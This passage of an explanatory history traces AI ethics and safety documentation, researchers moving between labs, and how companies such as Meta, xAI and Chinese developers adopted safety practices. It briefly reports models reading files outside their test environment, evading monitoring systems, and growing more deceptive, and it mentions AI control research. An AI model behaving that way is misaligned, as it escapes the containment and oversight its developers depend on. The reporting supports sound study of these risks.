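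Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said she would agree on a date to leave unless Google told her who had objected and met her other conditions. She also emailed colleagues to criticise Google's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that Timnit Gebru had resigned. He told staff that she had submitted a paper for review a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that Google applied the two-week rule unevenly. Gebru believed Google was censoring her and punishing her for speaking up about discrimination.

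Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Journalists reported that she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender at Google and about Gebru's dismissal. "Stochastic Parrots" came out in March, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

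Companies' responses seem to have depended more on how much the work would require them to change than on whether it was documentation or criticism. Model cards required little of Google, and it continued to publish them. Limiting datasets to what people could document would have ruled out the way Google and its competitors were building language models. Microsoft tolerated an audit of its face software by its own employee, but it could fix the fault the audit found without giving up the product.

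But the departures also involved arguments about deadlines, emails and confidential files, so they can't show how Google would have treated the paper alone. DeepMind, also owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides a better test. Its researchers began a survey of the harms of language models in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) covered much of the same ground as "Stochastic Parrots", including prejudice, false information and environmental damage, and cited it. So Alphabet could tolerate a list of these dangers, though it may have been less willing to tolerate a recommendation to build smaller datasets, or a prominent employee who also criticised how it treated its staff.

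### DeepMind's survey of harms

The DeepMind survey is one of the best examples of the two groups working together. Its 23 authors included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, and Abeba Birhane, an AI ethics researcher. They drew on research in both AI safety and AI ethics and described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
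- leaks of private or dangerous information
- false or misleading information
- deliberate misuse, such as fraud or writing code for cyberattacks
- harms from talking to a chatbot that seems human
- damage to jobs, the environment and equal access to technology

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". This let them discuss both a stereotype that models already repeated and a cyberattack that nobody had yet seen, without implying that the evidence for each was equally strong.

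The survey had to leave out some of what each group cared about most. It excluded superintelligence and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. It also excluded the working conditions of people who label training data, a long-standing concern of AI ethics researchers. The two groups cooperated most easily on the harms of current language models, where neither had to accept the other's broader worldview.

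### What is in a system card now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic doesn't say where each section came from, so the sources below are inferred from the contents.

| Part of the card | Pages | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, crowdworkers, permitted uses and testing | 3 | Model cards and datasheets |
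| Scaling-policy tests | 31 | Existential-safety researchers |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Computer security and scaling policies |
| Harmful requests, child safety and mental health | 11 | Trust-and-safety departments |
| Bias and integrity | 7 | AI ethics researchers and political pressure |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 | Computer security and trust and safety |
| Alignment | 49 | Existential-safety researchers |
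| Model welfare (whether the model itself might be harmed) | 27 | Researchers on the moral status of AI |
| Capabilities | 40 | Ordinary performance testing |

Anthropic kept the idea of the model card but changed most of its contents. The scaling-policy and alignment sections take up 80 pages, while bias and integrity get seven. Even those seven pages have mixed origins. One part uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Another measures political even-handedness, which Anthropic has reported for each model since February 2025. Fortune (2025) linked the company's public emphasis on neutrality to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

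The contents list has no section comparing how well the model works for people of different races, sexes or ages, though Anthropic does test different languages. Mitchell and colleagues considered such comparisons essential. The comparisons are easier to make for a program that analyzes faces than for a chatbot, which usually has no information about who is typing. But a company could recruit different groups of people and measure how well the chatbot works for them.

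Anthropic describes its training data in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by models. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on where the data came from and how OpenAI filtered it. Neither description would answer most of the questions in a datasheet. Mitchell's team had allowed companies to describe their training data briefly, and both companies did so.

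On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI now publish embarrassing results that the original model card didn't require. Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade the systems monitoring it when researchers told it to try. Existential-safety researchers had worried about such behaviour long before models were capable of it. Anthropic seems to have kept the arrangement for its next model, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, follows much the same order.

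### The two groups' claims

AI ethics researchers have the better claim to having originated the documents, because they published the formats first and OpenAI's staff acknowledged drawing on them. They had also measured harm in products that people were using, while existential-safety researchers were still illustrating their concerns with hypothetical cleaning robots. Existential safety has been criticized for diverting money and attention from present harms, and Gebru has also argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, promotes a dangerous kind of AI safety.

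Existential-safety researchers can reply that a card is only as useful as the tests it reports. If companies had simply filled in the 2018 template, readers would learn little about whether a model could help make a weapon or deceive its testers. They also complain, with some justification, that some ethics researchers underestimated what language models would become. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which is hard to reconcile with the description of language models as parrots. But the ethics researchers' warnings about energy, prejudice and undocumented data didn't depend on that description.

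AI ethics research has produced work that engineers can use. A model card is a form that an engineer can fill in, and Wu used the idea almost immediately. Engineers' complaint that ethics research is too vague to use applies better to general statements of principle, which Raji and colleagues themselves criticised for offering little accountability.

### What studies of the divide can show

Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, but the separation was real but modest when they looked at longer chains of co-authors. Five steps connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The scarcity of direct collaboration therefore may not mean that the two groups had little influence on each other.

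Roytburg and Miller also concluded that a few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people connecting almost any two groups in a field like this.

Co-authorship also doesn't reliably show who borrowed from whom. Wu didn't need to write a paper with Mitchell to use her format. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because they are a noisy sign of influence, and their data leave out company reports, where OpenAI acknowledged what it had borrowed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a 2026 comparison of papers, found large differences in subject matter, but people can borrow a form and change its subject, as the system cards show.

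### Who should get the credit

Datasheets, model cards and bias audits came from AI ethics researchers, while scaling policies and tests for deception or loss of control came from existential-safety researchers. Both groups contributed to system cards and to the practice of studying a range of social harms before releasing a language model. OpenAI's policy staff did such a study of GPT-2, using methods from both groups.

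Published safety documentation would have appeared at about the same time without the early safety teams. Google's researchers had designed the model card for their own reasons, other groups were designing alternatives, and developers who shared models on Hugging Face had a reason to use model cards. OpenAI's early adoption probably helped make such documents normal among frontier labs, but Google was also publishing model cards. The sections on catastrophic misuse and alignment would have come later and been weaker. System cards might have covered more about which people a model serves badly, and much less about whether it tries to escape its tests.

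## How did people who changed jobs carry safety practices with them?

Jeff Wu added usage advice inspired by the model card to GPT-2's web page, and he needed only a published paper to do it. Training on human feedback is harder to learn by reading. It requires knowing how to instruct the people who compare the answers, how strong a penalty to use and which earlier attempts failed, and papers leave much of this out. Researchers who study companies call this tacit knowledge. According to earlier work reviewed in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), it spreads mainly through people who change jobs, and companies learn by hiring engineers from more knowledgeable employers.

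People who change jobs can rebuild a safety practice at the new organisation, demand it as a condition of joining, write it into policy from a government post, or use old contacts to coordinate with other labs. The table lists ten people who moved and their recorded contributions afterwards.

| Person | Career | Contribution after moving |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain, until 2016; OpenAI, 2016–2020; Anthropic, from 2021 | Helped bring human feedback and red-teaming to Anthropic, and drafted its scaling policy |
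| Daniela Amodei | OpenAI, 2018–2020; Anthropic, from 2021 | Co-founded Anthropic; no particular practice on record |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI, 2016–2020; Anthropic, from 2021 | Co-wrote Anthropic's first large red-teaming study |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, 2016–2020; OpenAI, 2021–2024; Anthropic, from 2024 | Co-led InstructGPT at OpenAI, then took his later OpenAI research topics to Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, 2017–2019; DeepMind, 2019–2023; UK AI Security Institute, 2024–2026 | Worked on human feedback and automated red-teaming at DeepMind, and advised on the Seoul commitments |
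| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017–2021; Alignment Research Center, 2021–2024; US government, from 2024; OpenAI Foundation board, from 2026 | Set up outside testing of models and designed much of the scaling-policy idea |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI; ARC Evals (later METR), from 2022 | Led tests for dangerous abilities |
| Toby Shevlane | Doctoral research on GPT-2's release; DeepMind, by 2023 | Led DeepMind's paper on testing for extreme risks |
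| Miles Brundage | Future of Humanity Institute, until 2018; OpenAI, 2018–2024; now an institute for checking AI companies' claims | Worked on staged release and red-teaming at OpenAI |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy; OpenAI's board, 2017–2021; Anthropic, from 2025 | Helped word METR's statement on scaling policies, and advised on Anthropic's safeguards |

### Starting again at Anthropic

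The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Fortune reports that seven founders came from OpenAI and left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Dario Amodei said he had wanted to build a model that people could trust more.

Anthropic is the clearest case of people taking a practice with them when they changed jobs. By 2022 it was training its models on human feedback and had published its first large red-teaming study, which several former OpenAI staff co-wrote. Anthropic had no managers before its founders arrived, so nobody could have chosen these practices first and then hired the founders to carry them out.

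Leike's first move is a weaker example of someone carrying a practice to a new lab. He joined OpenAI from DeepMind in 2021 and helped lead the work on InstructGPT, but his new colleagues had already trained language models on human feedback.

Jan Leike changed labs for the second time in May 2024, taking his research programme from OpenAI to Anthropic. At OpenAI he had co-led the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. He announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" at Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). His new team's topics included weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people might someday have to supervise AI more capable than they are. OpenAI had published its main paper on the subject five months before he moved.

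Irving had led a team that trained language models with human feedback, and he took that experience to DeepMind, where he worked on a chatbot called Sparrow. DeepMind had helped to invent the method in 2017 but applied it to language models only after he arrived. His arrival may not explain the timing, because DeepMind also had no very large language model until Gopher.

Irving learned from Sparrow that good behaviour doesn't always extend to new tasks. He told 80,000 Hours that the researchers had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, its answers were still polite, but it would write horribly racist poems.

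This matched a disagreement between Irving and Amodei at OpenAI in about 2018. Amodei thought that if a lab trained a model on good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving doubted this would work for a model much more capable than people, because nobody would have examples of how such a model behaves. They still disagreed in 2026.

Former colleagues can carry the same method to different companies and draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic's founders took OpenAI's methods with them when they left, but Irving described Anthropic as relying mainly on explaining good behaviour to its models, with a few firm rules, and OpenAI as relying on many more rules.

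### Old colleagues at competing labs

When people leave one lab for several others, those labs end up employing people who know each other. DeepMind's paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks", published in May 2023, drew on such connections. Its lead author, Toby Shevlane, had studied the release of GPT-2 as a doctoral student, interviewing OpenAI's staff and people who had copied the model, such as Connor Leahy.

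Toby Shevlane's co-authors on "Model evaluation for extreme risks" included Paul Christiano and Jack Clark, who had both worked at OpenAI until about the end of 2020, and Jade Leung, who still worked there. Staff at competing labs could therefore agree publicly on which dangerous abilities to test for. ARC Evals' role in scaling policies depended on the same group of people.

Old contacts can also help with work quite different from what brought people together. Irving had hired Barnes at OpenAI to study debate as a way of supervising AI. She had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed one weakness after another in the rules, but couldn't stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Later, at ARC Evals, she tested models for dangerous abilities.

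### Conditions of taking a job

None of these ten people is known to have made a safety practice a condition of taking a job, though some may have, since employment contracts are usually private. The closest documented case is the sale of DeepMind in 2014, when its founders reportedly got Google to agree to a safety and ethics board before they became its employees. They had a company to sell, which gave them more bargaining power than a researcher with a job offer.

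Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. Joining gave him an unusual opportunity to set conditions, but he named none in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could check.

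Researchers can put pressure on a company without stating conditions by going where they can do the work they want. Amodei chose OpenAI in 2016 partly for this reason, and Leike chose Anthropic in 2024. A lab that wants to hire such researchers has a reason to keep a safety team.

### From labs to governments

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and in April 2024 joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research at AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the benefits were often worth it but was uneasy about this. He also thought that too few senior researchers were doing technical work to inform policy.

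Irving, a former lab researcher, helped write safety practices into an international agreement. Within days of joining AISI, he was advising on the wording of the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that his job was to make sure the technical details were right. But the British government had asked companies about "responsible capability scaling" months before he joined, so he improved the text of a policy that others had already chosen.

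Irving had more time to shape the institute's research. Soon after he joined, it started a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The institute also studied AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to do harm. At first, no company had such defences, so one group of researchers built simulated ones and another attacked them. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitors that check what their AI agents have done. Irving welcomed this but didn't claim that his institute had caused it.

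Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security, and advise on how to reduce the risks. ARC Evals, part of his non-profit, had been doing similar work. The government had set up the institute before appointing him, so it would probably have tested models without him, but few other candidates had started an organisation that did such testing.

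Irving had assumed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, where researchers have the best access to models. After two years in government, he called this "a bad take". He wrote that some work does need that access, but that habit and groupthink had led safety staff at the companies to consider too few approaches. If he's right, the early safety researchers might have achieved more outside the labs than people assumed at the time.

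### Counting the moves

Figures from 2025 and 2026 show Anthropic gaining staff from its competitors. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The ratios show the direction of movement but not how many people moved, since eight people moving one way and one the other would give the same ratio as 800 and 100.

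Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported newer figures from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, and OpenAI hired 5.7.

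Neither set of figures counts safety staff separately. Zeki's includes research scientists, so someone like Leike would appear in it, but his research subject would not. It leaves out managers, executives and people in non-technical jobs, which would exclude most policy staff. DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left because of money, low morale and a shift from open-ended research to products. A large flow of engineers to Anthropic may therefore have little to do with safety, and the engineers may not bring any safety practices with them.

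Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that departures during 2024 had left about 16. The estimate is rough, and Kokotajlo had become a critic of OpenAI, but Goldman could name many of those who had left.

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so the 14 departures came to less than 2% of its staff, a loss that company-wide figures would hide. Sherwood News found OpenAI's overall turnover remarkably low in the same period. The flow of safety researchers seems to have continued after 2024. In January 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) described Anthropic as still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI, and mentioned the departure of Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead.

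Even a complete count would involve awkward decisions about how to classify people. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI, left in late 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. One could count her as a safety expert OpenAI regained, or as one who now works on making AI more capable.

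### Could the practices have spread without anyone moving?

People who changed jobs carried some safety practices with them as documents, including model cards and, once there were public examples, scaling policies. Documents spread easily because a newcomer can copy the headings and learn the rest by filling them in.

Safety ideas also spread through meetings. In March 2019, shortly after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI's staff held a dinner for researchers and managers from different organisations. The guests couldn't agree on whether companies should check for possible misuse before publishing research. But one of them, a senior figure at a large lab, had recently designed its procedure for reviewing papers, and someone from the Partnership recalled that this guest left keen to look into adding such a check. It is unknown whether the lab added one.

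A senior OpenAI employee was also in touch with Microsoft's AI policy team. In February 2020 Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter language model but didn't publish its weights. The employee attributed that decision to the concerns OpenAI had raised about machine-written text. He had an interest in believing this, and Microsoft may have just wanted to keep an expensive model to itself.

Labs can also cooperate more formally. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that one aim was to show how labs could work together. The exercise didn't require anyone to change jobs, but many former OpenAI staff worked at Anthropic by then, so it isn't a clear example of cooperation between labs without personal ties.

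The effect of the job changes is hardest to separate from the influence of the wider community. Several of the people who changed jobs had attended the same 2017 workshop on the misuse of AI, and OpenAI and DeepMind were working together on human feedback before Irving or Leike moved between them. If these people had stayed where they were, they would still have read each other's papers and met at conferences.

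The spread of training on human feedback is the best evidence that people changing jobs mattered. Any company could read OpenAI's 2019 paper on using the method with language models, yet Anthropic, which had former OpenAI staff, seems to have used it before Google did. Neither company was selling a chatbot yet, so Google may have had no reason to use the method, but Anthropic's founders already believed in it and knew how to use it.

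People who changed jobs probably brought human feedback and tests for dangerous abilities to new organisations sooner than papers would have. They made much less difference to safety documentation, and the spread of scaling policies depended on the original group mainly until there was a public example to copy. Papers may also be becoming a poorer substitute for people. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish and was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. When a lab publishes less, its competitors have to learn more from the people they hire.

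### What the departures did to OpenAI

When someone takes a practice to a new lab, fewer people may be left to defend it at the old one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that departures from OpenAI have concentrated safety research at Anthropic and at new companies, where it can have only a limited direct effect on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can still read what Anthropic publishes, so the claim applies more to unpublished know-how and to arguments inside OpenAI than to research in general.

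OpenAI's safety practices seem to have continued after the Amodeis, Clark, Olah, Brown, Christiano and others left around the start of 2021. Over the next two years, the company trained InstructGPT and brought in outside experts to test DALL-E 2 and GPT-4. These efforts were larger than most of its earlier safety work.

Wu, Brundage and John Schulman stayed at OpenAI and Leike joined in 2021, so the company still had people to do this work. Human feedback had also begun to improve OpenAI's products, so work on it no longer depended on people who cared about safety. OpenAI might have done more if Anthropic's founders had stayed, but then Anthropic would not have existed to publish the first scaling policy.

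Several of the people who had provided that continuity left OpenAI in 2024. Leike left in May, Schulman and Wu had gone by August, and Brundage left in October. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was also breaking up Brundage's team, which studied how ready the company and the world were for AGI. A colleague who had worked on dangerous-capability evaluations resigned soon afterwards, seeing no place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

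Some of the problems with OpenAI's precautions came before these departures, so the departures can't fully explain any later decline. According to Fortune's sources, staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. Leike announced his resignation the next day, and soon said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He and others left at least partly because their influence had already shrunk.

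OpenAI's written safety practices survived the second wave of departures better than its long-term research did. The company kept its Preparedness Framework, revised it in 2025 and still publishes system cards. Aleksander Madry's team had written the framework, so it never depended entirely on the early safety staff. Kokotajlo told Goldman that remaining staff found it harder than before to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over that research. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

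After the first wave of departures, in 2021, OpenAI could replace one group of early safety researchers with another. By the second wave, in 2024, Anthropic was an obvious place for such researchers to go, so OpenAI had to compete for them with a company its own former staff had founded.

Christiano returned to OpenAI in 2026, when he joined the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He doubted that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would remain a government adviser but take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations, the work the government had hired him to do.

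## What did companies without early safety teams do?

The early safety researchers mostly moved among OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, a few institutes and governments. Other companies built large language models without them. These companies include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in China.

No public record shows that any of the eight companies employed people to work on catastrophic risk from AI before 2022. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not exist until 2023. Meta had a red team and researchers who studied fairness, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world. There is no public evidence of such work at Amazon, Alibaba or Zhipu.

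Microsoft is the hardest to classify. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher there, organised a meeting of AI scientists in 2009 on the long-term future of AI, including the fear of losing control of it. But unlike DeepMind, Microsoft didn't build a team to work on these issues. Companies rarely publish staff lists, so a few people may have worked on them unnoticed.

### Eleven companies compared

The first two dates for each company mark the earliest clear public examples, and some companies may have started sooner. "Service" means people use the flagship model under the company's control, and "weights" means anyone can download it.

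| Company | Red-teaming of a language model | Model card | Scaling policy | Flagship in 2026 | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2019 | 2019 | December 2023 | Service | Yes |
| DeepMind | 2022 | 2021 | May 2024 | Service | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2022 | 2023 | September 2023 | Service | Yes |
| Meta | 2021 | 2022 | February 2025 | Service | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2022 | 2023 | February 2025 | Service | Some |
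| Amazon | 2024 | 2024 | February 2025 | Service | Some |
| xAI | 2023 | 2023 | February 2025 (draft) | Service | Claimed, but no testers named |
| Mistral | Unclear | 2023 | None | Weights | None public |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 2023 | None | Weights | None public |
| Alibaba | Unclear | 2023 | None | Service | None public |
| Zhipu | 2024 | 2023 | None | Weights | None |

Red-teaming and model cards don't distinguish the companies that had early safety researchers from those that didn't. Even companies that ignored most other precautions attached some kind of card to their models, though a card can be little more than a list of technical details.

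Companies with early safety teams did publish scaling policies sooner. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published theirs between nine and seventeen months before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The latter three could have acted earlier. The UK government lists them all among the companies that described their safety policies for its November 2023 summit, and Amodei explained Anthropic's scaling policy there, so they knew what one looked like. They published their own only when the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul arrived.

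### Meta: from Galactica to Muse

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. Users soon got its public demo to write confident nonsense, including an encyclopedia article about the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days.

Meta had tested Galactica for bias and warned users that language models make things up, but it had not trained the model on human feedback. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after Galactica came out. ChatGPT also invented facts, but the public was far more forgiving. Human feedback was probably one reason, since OpenAI had used it to teach ChatGPT to decline some requests and admit mistakes. Meta had also presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who expect accuracy, while OpenAI had presented ChatGPT simply as a chatbot.

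In February 2023 Meta tried a more cautious release. Researchers could apply for the weights of a new model, LLaMA, if they agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. OpenAI had shared the unreleased versions of GPT-2 with only four research groups. Meta had many more applicants, and a single leak let anyone get the weights without applying.

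Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 and allowed most companies to use them commercially. By then it had adopted many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices. It trained Llama 2 on more than a million human comparisons of model responses that it had collected itself, along with comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI had made public.

More than 350 people took part in red-teaming Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta measured progress by the number of successful attacks per person per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model as Meta retrained it. The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and Meta reported that they found little.

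No law required these tests. Meta may have copied the idea from OpenAI, which had described similar tests for GPT-4 four months earlier. The tests had limited value because Meta released the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, so the lower rate of successful attacks protected the public only from people who used the model without retraining it.

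Meta's scaling policy followed in February 2025. A LessWrong post about it is dated 3 February, a week before the Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul promises. The policy's main rule, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is that Meta will stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" threshold if the company can't reduce the danger. But Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack.

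Suppose a competitor's chatbot can already help people make a dangerous virus. A Meta model with the same ability might not count as unique, even though it would give attackers a second source of help. Meta could argue that holding its model back would achieve nothing while the other one is available. That argument is reasonable if the competitor has published its model's weights, but much weaker if the competitor monitors its users and Meta doesn't.

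In 2026 Meta began releasing a new family of models, called Muse, but did not publish the weights of the first one, Muse Spark. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies, Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards reached the company's "high" risk level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower and released the model. Some safeguards work only while a company controls the service, so this result gave Meta a reason not to publish the weights, as did the chance to sell access to the model. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, was out by July.

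Meta did better than OpenAI on the timing of outside safety tests, which matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing Muse Spark before most of its staff could use it. OpenAI said that outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after broad use inside the company.

Still, Muse Spark is poor evidence of what Meta would have done without the early safety teams, because by 2026 Meta was getting some of its expertise from the same people as OpenAI. Muse Spark's outside testers included Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Both had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In 2025 Meta had made Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

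### xAI: a worried founder without a safety team

Before starting xAI in 2023, Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, paid for the first large round of safety grants and co-founded OpenAI. Several of xAI's first engineers came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advised the company. xAI is therefore an example of a company whose founder feared existential risk but didn't build a strong team to address it, rather than one that had never heard of existential safety.

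xAI published a short model card with its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. The card mentioned that early users had tried to make the model misbehave, but gave no results. In February 2025 xAI released a draft scaling policy that applied only to future models it had not begun to develop. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline, and published one in August.

xAI's final policy was still vague, listing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" to make its models safer. METR compared twelve companies' policies and found that xAI's includes a condition for halting a release but none for halting development. It also lacks a testing schedule and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

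In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. In July Grok praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised, but the same week it released its next model, Grok 4, without a model card. It published the card about six weeks later.

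Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. xAI limited the feature after several governments intervened. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, partly because of the incident.

An early safety team like OpenAI's might not have prevented these failures. OpenAI's team worried mainly about much more capable systems, and sexual images are a familiar problem for trust-and-safety departments. Some scandals did lead to improvements. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which OpenAI and Google still didn't do for their own models in 2026.

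xAI's tests for catastrophic risks remained thin. The card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, gave scores on a few public tests of knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking but didn't assign the model a risk level. It showed that Grok had become more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, and no rule connected that result to the decision to release it. The card also had no results on whether Grok could speed up AI research. xAI pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in its software, but the programme explicitly excludes flaws in how its models behave.

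xAI described itself more favourably. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that xAI had substantially carried out its framework, based on the company's own answers. xAI also claimed to have commissioned outside tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Eight months later, reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". By then it had also stopped answering the institute's survey.

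At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked him whether he knew about the company's "safety card", meaning its system card. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Musk may have been joking, but he had worried about AI for more than a decade and had founded a company that has its own model cards, so he might have been expected to recognise the term.

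### What Chinese developers test

Chinese companies started with a different set of tests. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and file details of the model with regulators. Under a technical standard, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, including political ones, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

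Chinese regulators set up this search for unacceptable output to control what people read. It is much like the red-teaming that Facebook's researchers did, but it uses a censor's definition of what is unacceptable. The early safety teams had no obvious influence on it.

As of mid-2026, no binding national rule in China required tests for catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A draft standard in Shanghai lists several dangerous abilities a model might have, including helping someone make a biological weapon and copying itself, but calls for detailed tests only of its ability to help with cyberattacks. Voluntary national guidance recommends regular tests for loss of control.

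Some Chinese organisations have done more than the law requires. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, be more open about them and support research on the safety of advanced AI. The commitments resembled those companies made in Seoul seven months earlier, but didn't require signatories to define a level of risk at which they would stop.

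In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, published a safety framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety with Chinese and foreign researchers. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. One that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or released until the danger is under control.

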